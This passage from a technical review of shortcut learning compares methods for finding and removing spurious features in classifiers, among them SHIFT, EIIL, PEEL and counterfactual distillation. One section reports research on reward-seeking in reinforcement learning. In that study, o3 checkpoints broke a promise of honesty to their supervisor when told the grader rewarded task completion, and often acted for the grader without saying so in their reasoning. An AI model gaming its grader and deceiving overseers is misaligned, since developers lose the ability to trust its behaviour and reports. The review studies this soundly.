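Masking helped in five of the eight settings and made little difference in the other three. The largest gains came where ordinary autoencoders did worst. Even at the best score, 32.8, ablation closed only about a third of the gap. By the same formula, the original SHIFT experiment would score about 86 without retraining.

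The two figures are not directly comparable. Marks and colleagues used autoencoders throughout their model and had a person judge the features, while Narayanaswamy and colleagues used one fairly small autoencoder at a single layer and selected features automatically. The low scores could therefore reflect a weaker version of the method as well as harder tasks. They still show that the success on nurses and professors does not necessarily carry over to other models and autoencoders.

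An autoencoder can also describe a model's activations more accurately and yet be less useful for removing a shortcut. For Pythia-160M with ordinary training, going from 40 to 160 active features increased the share of the variation that the autoencoder reproduced from 77% to 88%, but the removal score fell from 25.8 to 8.4. The shortcut may have been spread over more features, so that ablating the most important ones left more of it in place. On Gemma-2-2B, both measures rose over that range, so a developer choosing an autoencoder to remove a shortcut can't rely on either higher or lower reconstruction accuracy.

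The critics of the original test consider these newer tasks an improvement but still too artificial, because gender, sentiment and product type all leave obvious traces in individual words. They suggest testing whether SHIFT can separate a preference for correct answers from a preference for flattering ones in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. They also want comparisons with simpler tools, such as word deletion and ordinary probes, to see whether the results justify training autoencoders.

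## Who or what identifies the shortcut

SHIFT relies on a person to judge which features are irrelevant to the task, and IRM relies on a record of which environment each example came from. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can find the shortcut from the training examples alone, because the same examples can come from two worlds in which different features are stable.

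### Two worlds with the same training data

Their example uses Coloured MNIST with two equally large environments. In World 1, the label depends on the digit's shape, and the reliability of colour varies between environments. In World 2, the label depends on colour, and the reliability of shape varies.

| How often the feature matches the label | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|
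| World 1, shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| World 1, colour | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| World 2, shape | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| World 2, colour | 85% | 85% | 85% |

If nobody recorded the environments, a developer has only the pooled data, and these are identical in the two worlds. Both features match the label in 63.75% of the examples, only colour does in 21.25%, only shape does in 11.25%, and neither does in 3.75%. The argument then runs as follows:

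1. The process that produced the data determines which feature is stable. Lin and colleagues count the direct causes of the label as the stable features.
2. Without environment records, a training method receives only inputs and labels.
3. Two processes with different stable features can produce the same inputs and labels in the same proportions.
4. A method that receives the same data in both worlds has no basis for returning a different model in each.
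5. If the unstable feature later reverses, that model fails in at least one of the worlds.

Alavi gives a short proof of the last step. Take an image whose shape indicates one label and whose colour indicates the other. After the reversal, the correct label is the one indicated by shape in World 1 and by colour in World 2. Any classifier is right about this image in exactly one world, so its accuracies on such images in the two worlds add up to 100%. Lin and colleagues also extend the third step beyond this example, proving that a rival process exists for every dataset of the general type they study.

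### Methods that infer the environments

Some methods are nevertheless designed to find invariant features without environment records. One is EIIL, introduced in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2021). It trains a reference model in the ordinary way, then divides the training examples into two artificial environments, chosen so that the reference model violates IRM's condition as strongly as possible. If the reference model relies on colour, the ideal division puts the images whose colour matches the label in one environment and the rest in the other. Colour then predicts the label perfectly in the first and is always wrong in the second, so invariance learning discards it.

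Training with inferred environments raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 18% compared with ordinary training. On Coloured MNIST, the inferred environments worked better than the ones supplied with the dataset because they differ more sharply from one another.

The method's outside information is the assumption that the reference model relies on the shortcut. Creager and colleagues say that the method depends on this assumption. Lin and colleagues tested what happens when it is false by building a second dataset to match World 2, where colour is the feature to keep. In both test environments, the unstable feature matched the label only 10% of the time.

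| Method | Environment records | Test accuracy, shape is stable | Test accuracy, colour is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | no | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | no | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Learning from Failure | no | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| IRM | yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| Training on the stable feature alone | no | 72.1% | 85.0% |

EIIL discarded colour in both worlds, which was right in one and badly wrong in the other. Learning from Failure, which gives more weight to examples that a simple network gets wrong, had the opposite problem. Only IRM, which was given the true environments, came close to the best possible result in both.

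Full environment records are not always necessary. Lin and colleagues' method, also called ZIN, uses information that is easier to obtain, such as when or where someone collected each example. It searches for the division by time or place under which the model's current features appear least stable, while training the model to use features that remain stable under that division. This can work only if the shortcut's link to the label changes with the recorded variable. For instance, the time of day would not expose a shortcut that is equally reliable in the morning and the evening.

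Group labels, edited inputs and human judgement can also supply the missing information. Group labels identify the shortcut, and a person can say what the task is for. Editing an input, such as by changing its background, assumes that the correct label stays the same.

### When the stable feature is the wrong one

Environment records identify the shortcut only if the stable feature is also the one people want. This condition can fail in reinforcement learning, where a language model attempts many tasks, a grader (often a program) scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies reward-seeking, in which a model bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards.

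Mathematics and programming require different skills, but a model can score highly in both by doing what the grader rewards. Where a grader is flawed, doing so earns a higher score than doing what the developers intended. A method that identifies core features only by their stability across the training environments would therefore classify what the grader rewards as the core feature and what the developers intended as the shortcut.

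Adding more varied environments, the usual remedy for a shortcut, may not work when the shortcut is to anticipate the grader's preference. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that correctly anticipates each grader scores well in every new environment, so training does not penalise it. Because the grader decides the reward, its preference and the reward cannot differ in any training example.

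Varied training could even help reward-seeking spread. If training covers 100 environments equally, a skill useful in only one of them improves during a hundredth of the training. A habit of working out what the grader will reward can improve in all of them, provided that it carries over between environments and earns more than the specific skills do. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that spreading a fixed amount of computation over more varied tasks favors strategies that work in many of them, including reward-seeking.

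*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates the basic mechanism in a very small model. The reward depended only on an action's quality, but the actions also had an assigned trait that was correlated with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. A shortcut gains weight in a classifier for much the same reason, though this experiment does not involve reasoning about graders.

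The best evidence of reward-seeking comes from Højmark and colleagues, who studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, these preferences are swapped. They then gave each copy a programming task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest with its supervisor.

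A late version broke the promise in 87% of about 300 attempts when the documents said the grader rewards task completion, and in 9% when they said it rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The effect of the grader's supposed preference therefore grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 programming tests, the model also sided with the grader more often as training went on, although the strength of the trend varied. The results changed little when the researchers set two other authorities against each other.

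This procedure changes what the model believes about the grader, which creates the disambiguating cases that training lacks. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been less reliable, because a capable model may recognise the statement as a test. Reading the model's written reasoning would also miss some cases. On tests aimed at reward-seeking, two versions of o3 mentioned their graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took the action that suited the grader in 39% to 42%.

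This kind of training does not always produce reward-seeking. The blogger vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the method on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The o3 result still shows that a feature can work in every training environment and be one the developers would reject. They can reject it because they know what the model is for, which comparing environments would not reveal.

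### What inspecting the model adds

Inspecting a network's weights and activations, which a behavioural method ignores, can reveal that the network relies on colour, but not whether colour is the stable feature. If a network starts from random weights, training computes everything inside it from the data and some random numbers. The data are the same in Lin and colleagues' two worlds, so the same random numbers produce identical networks in both.

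A pretrained network, such as the language model that Marks and colleagues used, is different because its weights also depend on other data. Even so, nothing in that model's activations marked gender as unreliable. People removed the gender features because they knew what the classifier was for. Unlike invariance learning, this kind of judgement can reject a feature that is stable but unwanted, such as the grader's approval. But it can also be wrong. In World 2, someone who assumed that a dataset of handwritten digits must be about shape would remove colour and keep the feature that fails.

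The meaning of an internal feature can be ambiguous too. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary English-to-Spanish translation system that has to choose between a masculine and a feminine word for "the doctor". In its training data, all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. Suppose a researcher finds a neuron that makes the system choose the masculine word. The researcher can't tell from the training data whether the neuron responds to doctors, which would mean the system infers gender from a profession, or to men, in which case the system may be doing nothing wrong.

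A sentence about a female doctor or a male nurse would help to decide between the two features. The researcher needs only the sentence and the neuron's activation, not a correct translation. Inspection can therefore use unlabelled examples, which are often easier to obtain than labelled ones, but it still needs examples that separate the two features.

Lee and colleagues raise the same concern about sparse autoencoders, because the directions an autoencoder learns depend on its training text. If gender and profession always go together in that text, one direction may represent both, and ablating it may have a different effect on text where they don't go together. They cite a case where researchers used chat-format conversations to identify a feature for refusing requests, and the feature did not carry over to ordinary web text.

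Inspection helps in practice because a person has to judge only a short list of features, as in the experiment by Marks and colleagues.

### Finding shortcuts that nobody suspected

A list of shortcuts is most useful if it includes one that nobody had thought of. The machine learning group bit-ml introduced a tool called BEE in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2026) that produces such a list from how a classifier's weights change during training. BEE uses a pretrained model that turns images and words into lists of numbers, called embeddings, in the same space, so the embedding of the word "grass" can be compared directly with that of a photograph.

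BEE keeps this model fixed and trains a linear classifier on the embeddings. The weights for each class start at the embedding of the class's name, such as "cow", and then move towards whatever helps to predict the label. The tool next collects candidate concepts, filters out those that define a class, and scores the rest:

score(k, c) = cos(wₖ, v(c)) − max over other classes j of cos(wⱼ, v(c))

Here wₖ is the trained weights of class k, v(c) is the embedding of concept c, and cos is the cosine between the two. Suppose "grass" has a cosine of 0.30 with the weights for "cow", and its next-highest cosine with any class is 0.12. Its score is then 0.30 − 0.12 = 0.18. "Outdoors", with cosines of 0.30 for "cow" and 0.28 for "horse", would score only 0.02. The tool sorts the scores and places the cut-off where the curve bends most sharply.

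The main advantage of this approach is that it can identify a shortcut even if the shortcut causes no errors in the available data. If every cow in the training set stands on grass, a behavioural search for errors finds none, but the weights for "cow" may still have moved towards "grass". In the paper's ImageNet examples, the real object is clearly visible, yet adding an object related to a listed concept changes the prediction to a class that is not in the picture.

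Examples like these confirm that a listed concept can affect predictions, but they do not show how many shortcuts the list misses. BEE can find a concept only if it is among the candidates and the embeddings represent it. A faint difference in contrast between two X-ray machines might meet neither condition. The filter also has to separate concepts that define a class from those that do not. This requires the same decision about the purpose of the task that, according to Lin and colleagues' argument, cannot be made from the data.

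Alavi proposes a behavioural alternative called PEEL (Propose–Edit–Evaluate–Learn). It begins with a list of edits that should not affect the label, such as replacing the background or removing a watermark. A program applies each edit to a set of images, and a validator, usually another model, rejects edits that seem to have altered the object itself. PEEL then measures how much each edit changes the score behind the model's prediction and compares this with the effect of harmless changes such as mirroring the image. If the edit changes the score significantly more, the model is using the edited property. PEEL checks a sample of the accepted edits for mistakes, retrains the model on edited images, and repeats the process until no edit on the list has a noticeable effect.

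A second version, MD-PEEL, generates the list automatically. It compares images the model gets wrong or barely right with those it classifies correctly with the most confidence. One model describes the images in words, and a language model turns the differences into hypotheses. MD-PEEL identified the background on Waterbirds, gender on CelebA, and both shortcuts in UrbanCars, a set of car pictures in which the background and a nearby object are correlated with the type of car.

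The program did less well when scored against a list of keywords Alavi had fixed in advance. It named the shortcut on four of five datasets under a lenient rule and on two of five under a strict one, where it lost credit mostly for using plurals. The test also wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 placebo edits, such as swapping one land background for another, when it used the originally planned harmless edits as the comparison. Alavi later used the placebos as the comparison instead, which eliminated the false confirmations and did not change the shortcuts found.

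### Removing some shortcuts but not others

Real data usually contain several shortcuts, and any list of edits or interpretable features will probably be incomplete. Adding a second shortcut to the earlier worked example shows what can happen if someone removes only some of them. The core feature, which agrees with the label 90% of the time, has a weight of 2.20, and the original shortcut, which agrees 95% of the time, has a weight of 2.94. The second shortcut agrees 80% of the time, so its weight is ln(0.80 / 0.20) = 1.39.

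PEEL removes a shortcut by randomising it in the training images, so that it no longer predicts the label. Alavi proves that, in this simplified model, the shortcut's weight then falls to zero and the other weights stay the same. The table gives the resulting margin, which is the sum of the weights that support the correct label minus the sum of those that oppose it. A positive margin means a correct answer. The core feature supports the correct label in all of these cases.

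| Shortcuts removed | Neither reversed | Only the 95% shortcut reversed | Only the 80% shortcut reversed | Both reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.53 | 0.64 | 3.76 | −2.13 |
| Only the 80% shortcut | 5.14 | −0.75 | 5.14 | −0.75 |
| Only the 95% shortcut | 3.58 | 3.58 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Both | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.20 |

Before any correction, the model gives the right answer when only the 95% shortcut reverses, because the core feature and the weaker shortcut together outweigh it (2.20 + 1.39 − 2.94 = 0.64, calculated from unrounded weights). Removing the weaker shortcut lowers this margin to −0.75, so the model's answer is wrong. If the 95% shortcut is always wrong after a shift and the 80% shortcut is always right, this correction lowers accuracy from 90% to zero.

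Researchers call this the Whac-a-Mole effect, after the arcade game, because suppressing one shortcut makes another do more damage. The worst-case margin still improves with each removal, and removing the weaker shortcut first raises it from −2.13 to −0.75. Removing the 95% shortcut alone makes every margin positive, because the core feature then outweighs the remaining shortcut (2.20 against 1.39). In general, every group's margin is positive if the core feature's weight exceeds the total weight of the remaining shortcuts.

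The same calculation applies to removing a shortcut inside the model. Ablating the weaker shortcut in this classifier sets that shortcut's weight to zero and leaves the other weights unchanged, so the predictions are the same as after retraining on edited images. A person who ablates every shortcut they recognise can therefore make the model worse in some conditions if they miss a stronger one.

Alavi found the same pattern in neural networks. One experiment added a watermark to Waterbirds as a second shortcut:

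| Shortcuts removed | Accuracy, only background reversed | Accuracy, only watermark reversed | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 97.3% | 66.5% |
| Background | not given | 93.5% | 93.4% |
| Watermark | 86.2% | not given | 85.8% |
| Both | not given | not given | 98.2% |

The losses of about four and six points are small compared with the gains in the worst group. Losses were much larger in a task with pictures of cats and dogs, where Alavi added four artificial shortcuts, each a stronger cue than the animal. Removing a shortcut that still pointed to the right answer lowered accuracy by 32.7 points on average when another shortcut had reversed. With eight shortcuts, removing four lowered accuracy by 42.4 points when only the other four had reversed.

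Shortcuts are also harder to detect when there are many of them. Changing one shortcut rarely changes the prediction if seven others support the same answer. A test that counted changed predictions found no shortcut in three of five runs with the eight-shortcut data. PEEL's test, which measures how far the score moves, found all eight.

In the task with four shortcuts, PEEL reached a worst-group accuracy of 71.3%, compared with 43.6% for last-layer retraining and 34.4% for Group DRO, which had very few examples from the worst groups. But a version of PEEL that retrained only the last layer reached 19.0%, because the network had never learned to represent the animals well. Removing shortcuts from inside such a network would presumably have the same limitation.

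### Edits that damage the core feature

An edit may also make an image's label wrong. A program that is supposed to replace the background might repaint a landbird as a waterbird, while the image keeps the label "landbird". If the validator accepts such an image, the model learns during training to treat the bird's shape as less reliable than it is.

Let p be how often the core feature agrees with the label, and δ (delta) the share of accepted edits that reverse the core feature. Its agreement in the edited data is then

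p(1 − δ) + (1 − p)δ

For every group to stay correct, δ has to remain below

δ* = (p − σ(R)) / (2p − 1)

where R is the total log-odds of the shortcuts that remain, and σ (sigma) converts log-odds back into a probability. In the worked example, p is 0.90. If only the 80% shortcut remains, the tolerance is (0.90 − 0.80) / 0.80, or 12.5%. At that rate, the core feature agrees with the label in exactly 80% of the edited examples and has no advantage over the shortcut. If no shortcut remains, the tolerance rises to 50%. If the 95% shortcut remains, there is no tolerance at all, because the model already fails without any bad edits.

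The tolerance can vanish when the training data contain no other errors. Alavi proves that one wrongly accepted edit can then make a classifier ignore the core feature, if every remaining shortcut always predicts the correct label in training. In a simulation with 1,000 examples, a single bad edit drove worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps. A penalty on large weights restored some tolerance.

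Neural networks showed the fragility but not always the sharp threshold. On Waterbirds with a watermark, when PEEL removed only the background, 5% bad edits lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%, although the formula had predicted that the network would tolerate 10%. After this prediction failed, Alavi adjusted it for the fact that waterbirds make up only 21% of the images. The adjusted prediction is 3%, which fits the result. With cats and dogs, accuracy declined gradually, from 73.3% without bad edits to 54.7% with 30%.

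Checking a sample of edits by an independent method is therefore an important part of PEEL. In the Waterbirds experiment, Alavi deliberately included a type of edit that replaced the bird with one of the other class. All 50 sampled edits of this type failed the check, so the type was removed from the list. Worst-group accuracy was 98.2% with the check and 85.6% without it.

The same check supports a guarantee about new data. Leaving aside an allowance for the limited sample, the error rate on correctly edited images is at most

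error on ordinary images + (share of accepted edits that change the prediction) / (1 − rate of bad edits)

The guarantee requires that the validator does not favour certain kinds of image, and it covers only the listed types of edit. For held-out birds, its upper limit on error was about 8% to 9%, while the measured error was below 2%. It does not protect against an unlisted shortcut, and Lin and colleagues' argument implies that the training data alone could not do so either.

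### Exact and generated edits

PEEL's performance depends heavily on whether a program or an image generator makes the edits. In some benchmarks, images consist of separate layers, such as a bird pasted onto a background, so a program can replace one layer without changing the other. For these, Alavi gave MD-PEEL a library of exact edits. For the others, an image generator made the edits. The table shows worst-group accuracy. The last column gives the best result among Group DRO, Just Train Twice and last-layer retraining, all of which had group labels. Spawrious is an image collection in which location is the shortcut, and its two versions are named for how classes and locations correspond in training.

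| Dataset | Ordinary training | MD-PEEL, exact edits | MD-PEEL, generated edits | Best method with group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds with watermark | 66.5% | 98.0% | 78.9% | 89.6% |
| Waterbirds | 74.1% | 93.5% | 80.0% | 92.2% |
| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 94.1% | 72.0% | 86.9% |
| CelebA | 44.8% | none available | 42.8% | 89.9% |
| Spawrious, one-to-one | 55.1% | none available | 73.2% | 80.1% |
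| Spawrious, many-to-many | 34.1% | none available | 46.5% | 44.1% |

MD-PEEL with exact edits beat every method that used group labels. But the library contained the operations that matter on these benchmarks, so someone had already identified the shortcuts, and the program only had to match its hypotheses to the right operation. The result is a fair test of how well the method corrects for a shortcut, but only a weak test of whether it can discover one.

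Generated edits are closer to what a developer would have for a new problem. They improved on ordinary training on five of the six datasets but beat the best method with group labels on only one. The generator rarely damaged the object. It more often failed to change the shortcut, and only 14% to 43% of the accepted background edits turned a land background into water or the reverse. ShortcutProbe, a 2025 method that also works without group labels, beat generated edits on Waterbirds (85.6%), UrbanCars (88.5%) and CelebA (82.4%), but not on Spawrious.

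MD-PEEL fails most clearly on CelebA. It correctly flagged gender as a possible shortcut, but gender can't be cleanly separated from the rest of a portrait. In one of three runs, the check rejected the direct gender edit and left only a beard edit and an irrelevant one. In the other two, no edits remained, so the result was the ordinary model. A method that works on activations needs only a direction for gender, not a convincing altered face, which makes internal removal attractive for this kind of shortcut. However, the projection that Dreyer and colleagues tested on CelebA also removed much of what the network needed.

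## Comparisons of internal and behavioural corrections on the same models

The studies so far used different networks, datasets and amounts of outside information, so they cannot show whether internal corrections work better than behavioural ones. Delzer and Bender compared five corrections on the same biased image classifiers. Last-layer retraining and Group DRO are behavioural, while P-ClArC and RR-ClArC are internal. P-ClArC projects the shortcut's direction out of the activations, and RR-ClArC penalises sensitivity to that direction. The fifth method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), retrains the classifier on altered images.

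### Nine biased training sets

| Dataset | Task | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | tell whether a small square is dark or bright | brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | tell whether a person is smiling | opacity of an added watermark |
| CelebA Blond | tell blond from other hair | gender |
| Camelyon17 | detect tumours in tissue from two hospitals | colour of the stain |
| Follicles | tell early from growing ovarian follicles in rats | size of the follicle |

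A follicle is a small sac around an egg cell. Its stage depends on the layers of cells inside it, but growing follicles also tend to be larger.

Every dataset except Follicles has two versions, for a total of nine. In the symmetric version, the shortcut matches the label for 98% of each class, so the 800 training images fall into groups of 392, 8, 8 and 392. In the asymmetric version, one class is split evenly and the other is not, giving groups of 200, 200, 392 and 8. Another 200 validation images, used to choose settings, include only two from each rare group. Follicles is a real collection of 1,507 images with a weaker imbalance, and its smallest group has 93 training images.

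Delzer and Bender trained one network from random weights for each version and applied every correction to that network. Their main measure was average group accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on the four groups. On symmetric Squares, the uncorrected network scored 97.5% on the validation images, but its average group accuracy on the test images was 51.1%. It classified almost every image in the two large groups correctly and almost none in the two small ones.

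### How counterfactual knowledge distillation works

A counterfactual is a slightly altered input that makes the classifier give a different answer. In this study, CFKD had six steps:

1. Train an image generator on the same biased images as the classifier.
2. Change each training and validation image gradually until the classifier's answer flips, using the generator to keep the image realistic. Make four altered versions of each image, and block changes already used so that each version alters something different.
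3. Show each pair of images to a teacher, who decides whether the altered image really belongs to the other class.
4. If it does not, add it to the training data with the original label. If it does, discard it.
5. Retrain the classifier's last layer on the enlarged data.
6. Decide when to stop by the "feedback accuracy", the share of altered validation images that the teacher accepts as real changes of class.

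Suppose an unsmiling face has a faint watermark, and the classifier labels it "smiling" once the watermark is made darker. The teacher sees that the expression has not changed, so the image is added to the training data as an unsmiling face with a strong watermark. The original data contained almost no such faces.

In *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation*, Bender, Anders and colleagues (2023) developed counterfactual knowledge distillation after examining a follicle classifier with high test accuracy. Heatmaps of the pixels that supported its decisions indicated that it was not using the cell layers, but did not reveal what it was using. In the counterfactuals, the follicles grew or shrank, which showed that the classifier relied on their size. In a test on portraits with a brightness shortcut, feedback accuracy and accuracy on unbiased images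 rose together, while ordinary validation accuracy fell.

### Results with true group labels

The table gives average group accuracy on test images for seven of the nine versions. The last row averages the improvement over all nine.

| Version | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | Last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | 94.5% | 79.6% | 78.6% | 61.3% | 52.1% |
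| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1% | 91.5% | 92.4% | 85.2% | 77.1% | 73.9% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4% | 86.6% | 80.5% | 65.6% | 64.0% | 58.2% |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2% | 87.2% | 78.6% | 77.1% | 77.2% | 76.9% |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% | 72.1% | 72.6% | 63.2% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4% | 75.4% | 75.1% | 81.5% | 81.0% | 81.8% |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 83.9% | 79.8% | 76.6% | 79.2% | 82.7% |
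| **Mean gain in points** | | **19.4** | **14.3** | **10.6** | **6.6** | **4.2** |

CFKD had the highest average group accuracy in six of the nine versions, but the highest worst-group accuracy in only four. RR-ClArC had the highest worst-group accuracy in three, and Group DRO and last-layer retraining in one each. On symmetric Camelyon17, for example, CFKD's worst-group accuracy was 45.9%, compared with 68.7% for RR-ClArC.

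On asymmetric Camelyon17, CFKD did not improve average accuracy and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender could not find the cause. The altered tissue images looked plausible to them, but without expert knowledge they could not tell whether an image showed a tumour.

Last-layer retraining did far worse here than in its original tests on Waterbirds and CelebA, mainly because of the data used for retraining. Except on Follicles, it used 32 examples, eight from each group, all taken from the network's training images. In most cases the network classified all 32 correctly from the start, so the loss was close to zero and the weights hardly changed. On Follicles it used 372 examples, and the network classified only 81.6% of them correctly, which left errors to learn from. Kirichenko and colleagues had recommended separate examples because a network may already fit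 its training images, but Delzer and Bender wanted every method to start from the same images.

They also suggest that retraining the last layer may be too limited for Squares, because simple features such as brightness are easier to separate in earlier layers. Their own CFKD result counts against this, because CFKD also retrained only the last layer and reached 94.5%. The network's final activations must therefore have contained the brightness of the small square, and last-layer retraining on its own lacked examples that the network got wrong.

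Group DRO was at a similar disadvantage, because it is normally used from the start of training but here began with a network that had already fitted most of the rare examples.

### Unequal information

The five methods started from the same network and images, but not from the same additional information:

| Method | Group labels | Additional labelled images | Search for settings |
|---|---|---|---|
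| Last-layer retraining | yes | none | none |
| Group DRO | yes | none | small |
| P-ClArC and RR-ClArC | yes | none | large |
| CFKD | no | about 4,000 altered images, judged by the teacher | small |

Delzer and Bender used an oracle as the teacher, a network they had trained on data with groups of equal size. CFKD thus benefited indirectly from balanced data that the other methods never received. Bender and colleagues concede in the 2023 paper that an oracle is unsuitable for real use, because anyone with balanced data should train the model on it directly. The oracle stands in for a human expert, which is reasonable if the expert can judge the altered images as well as the oracle can.

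Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, tested parts of this assumption. On a version of Squares with a weaker shortcut, a human teacher improved the classifier, though less than the oracle did. With a teacher that answered at random, the classifier did no better than chance, so the benefit depends on correct judgements. Altering images with the same generator, but without targeting the classifier's weaknesses, raised the score on symmetric Squares only from 51.1% to 54.9% and did not improve the scores on Blond, Camelyon17 or Follicles.

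Neither control shows how much of CFKD's advantage comes from well-chosen images and how much from the oracle's thousands of additional judgements. Testing this would require the oracle to label an equal number of images that the generator had altered without guidance from the classifier. If training on those images worked nearly as well, CFKD's advantage would come mostly from the oracle.

The 2025 and 2026 papers also do not provide independent support for CFKD. Bender is the lead author of the papers that developed it, Delzer is a co-author of the 2025 paper, and CFKD's scores are identical on the five versions shared by both papers. The scores for last-layer retraining differ between the papers. On symmetric Camelyon17, it reached 71.9% in the 2025 paper and 63.2% in the 2026 paper, from the same uncorrected score. With so few rare images, a gap of several points between two methods may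 mean little.

### Whether CFKD is a mechanism-level method

Delzer and Bender conclude that methods based on explanations of the model generally outperform the others, and they count CFKD among the explanation-based methods. CFKD explains the classifier's decisions with counterfactuals, without anyone examining its activations or weights. The generator of these counterfactuals follows the gradients of a second network that imitates the classifier, and training that network usually requires only the classifier's outputs. CFKD is close to PEEL, since both retrain the classifier on edited images. The 2023 paper also relates CFKD to A-ClArC, a variant of P-ClArC that adds the shortcut to every example instead of removing it. But A-ClArC can make its change inside the network, while CFKD edits the image.

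The classification changes the result of the whole comparison:

- With CFKD on the side of the explanation-based methods, that side has the best score in eight of nine versions.
- With CFKD on the behavioural side, behavioural methods have the best score in seven of nine.
- Without CFKD, the two ClArC methods beat both last-layer retraining and Group DRO in seven of nine.

The comparison without CFKD best isolates the effect of access to the model's internals, because the four remaining methods had the same images and the same true group labels. The internal methods did better when rare examples were very scarce, but partly because Delzer and Bender used neither last-layer retraining nor Group DRO as its inventors intended.

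The lead also depends on the shortcut. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC gained 17 to 29 points on the two versions of Squares, where the shortcut is a single visible quantity, but only 0.9 to 2.4 points on the two versions of Blond, where the shortcut is gender. Gender shows in many features of a portrait, such as make-up, beard and hairstyle, and eight examples are probably too few to find a direction that captures them all.

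### Group labels from clustered explanations

Developers rarely have group labels, so Delzer and Bender repeated the comparison with labels from spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy). This method looks inside the network to find out which images it classifies by the same strategy. It begins by tracing each output backwards to the activations that produced it. Each activation i receives a relevance

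Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ

where zᵢⱼ is the contribution of activation i to activation j in the next layer. If two activations contribute 3 and 1 to a third whose relevance is 8, they receive 6 and 2. SpRAy then compares the relevance patterns of all images and places images with similar patterns close together on a map. A person or a program divides the map into clusters, and the person decides which clusters reflect the shortcut.

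The method worked well on Squares. On symmetric Smiling, it assigned 30 images to one of the rare groups, but only six belonged there. For four of the nine versions, it produced no usable labels: both versions of Blond, symmetric Camelyon17 and asymmetric Smiling. (One passage of the study names symmetric Smiling instead, but the study reports label quality and results for that version and has none for the asymmetric one.)

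The table shows average group accuracy with true labels and then with SpRAy labels.

| Version | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 52.1% → 52.1% | 61.3% → 64.2% | 78.6% → 76.1% | 79.6% → 86.8% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 73.9% → 68.8% | 77.1% → 76.8% | 85.2% → 76.2% | 92.4% → 90.4% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 57.5% → 54.0% | 56.3% → 59.6% | 65.9% → 64.6% | 68.7% → 57.0% |
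| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 81.8% → 77.5% | 81.0% → 77.0% | 81.5% → 76.5% | 75.1% → 75.8% |
| Follicles | 82.7% → 76.1% | 79.2% → 73.5% | 76.6% → 78.3% | 79.8% → 68.8% |

Most scores fell, and RR-ClArC on Follicles ended below the uncorrected 72.5%. Even these scores may overstate how well the corrections work. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable labels, so the researchers drew the clusters by hand. They already knew which shortcut they were looking for, and they doubt that someone without this knowledge could reproduce the labels.

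In some of its failures, SpRAy may have found real shortcuts that the researchers had not planned. On symmetric Camelyon17, it grouped images by a black bar that covered part of some slides and happened to appear only in the healthy class. On Blond, it often grouped portraits by background colour. The researchers had no labels to test whether either feature was a real shortcut.

### Choosing settings with two rare examples

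RR-ClArC's seven-point rise on symmetric Squares, where the SpRAy labels were almost perfect, is a sign of a validation problem. With two validation images from a rare group, accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and one image changes the four-group average by 12.5 points. In a symmetric version, a corrected model that is right on half of all rare images has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four rare validation images right. Someone who tries hundreds of settings will probably find several such models and may choose one.

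This affects the internal methods most, because they have the most settings. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC require a choice of layer and of how to calculate the direction, and RR-ClArC also requires a penalty weight. On asymmetric Blond, P-ClArC scored best in validation when applied after the first layer, but best on the test images when applied after the sixth. For RR-ClArC on symmetric Smiling with SpRAy labels, the model ranked twelfth in validation would have done about as well as the best model with true labels. CFKD avoids this problem because measuring feedback accuracy requires a reliable teacher but no rare examples.

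### Separating the features during training

A medical benchmark tested internal constraints with much more data. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared methods that store the core feature and the shortcut in different parts of a network. They used three tasks:

- tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, with the thickness of the writing as the shortcut;
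- detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the shortcut;
- detect deposits called drusen in retinal scans, with an artificial image distortion as the shortcut.

They drew the training sets from collections of about 40,000 to 100,000 images, and the shortcut matched the label in 95% of the examples. The network turns each image into four numbers. Two of them, z₁, predict the label, and the other two, z₂, predict the shortcut. Training minimises

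classification loss + λ · D(z₁, z₂)

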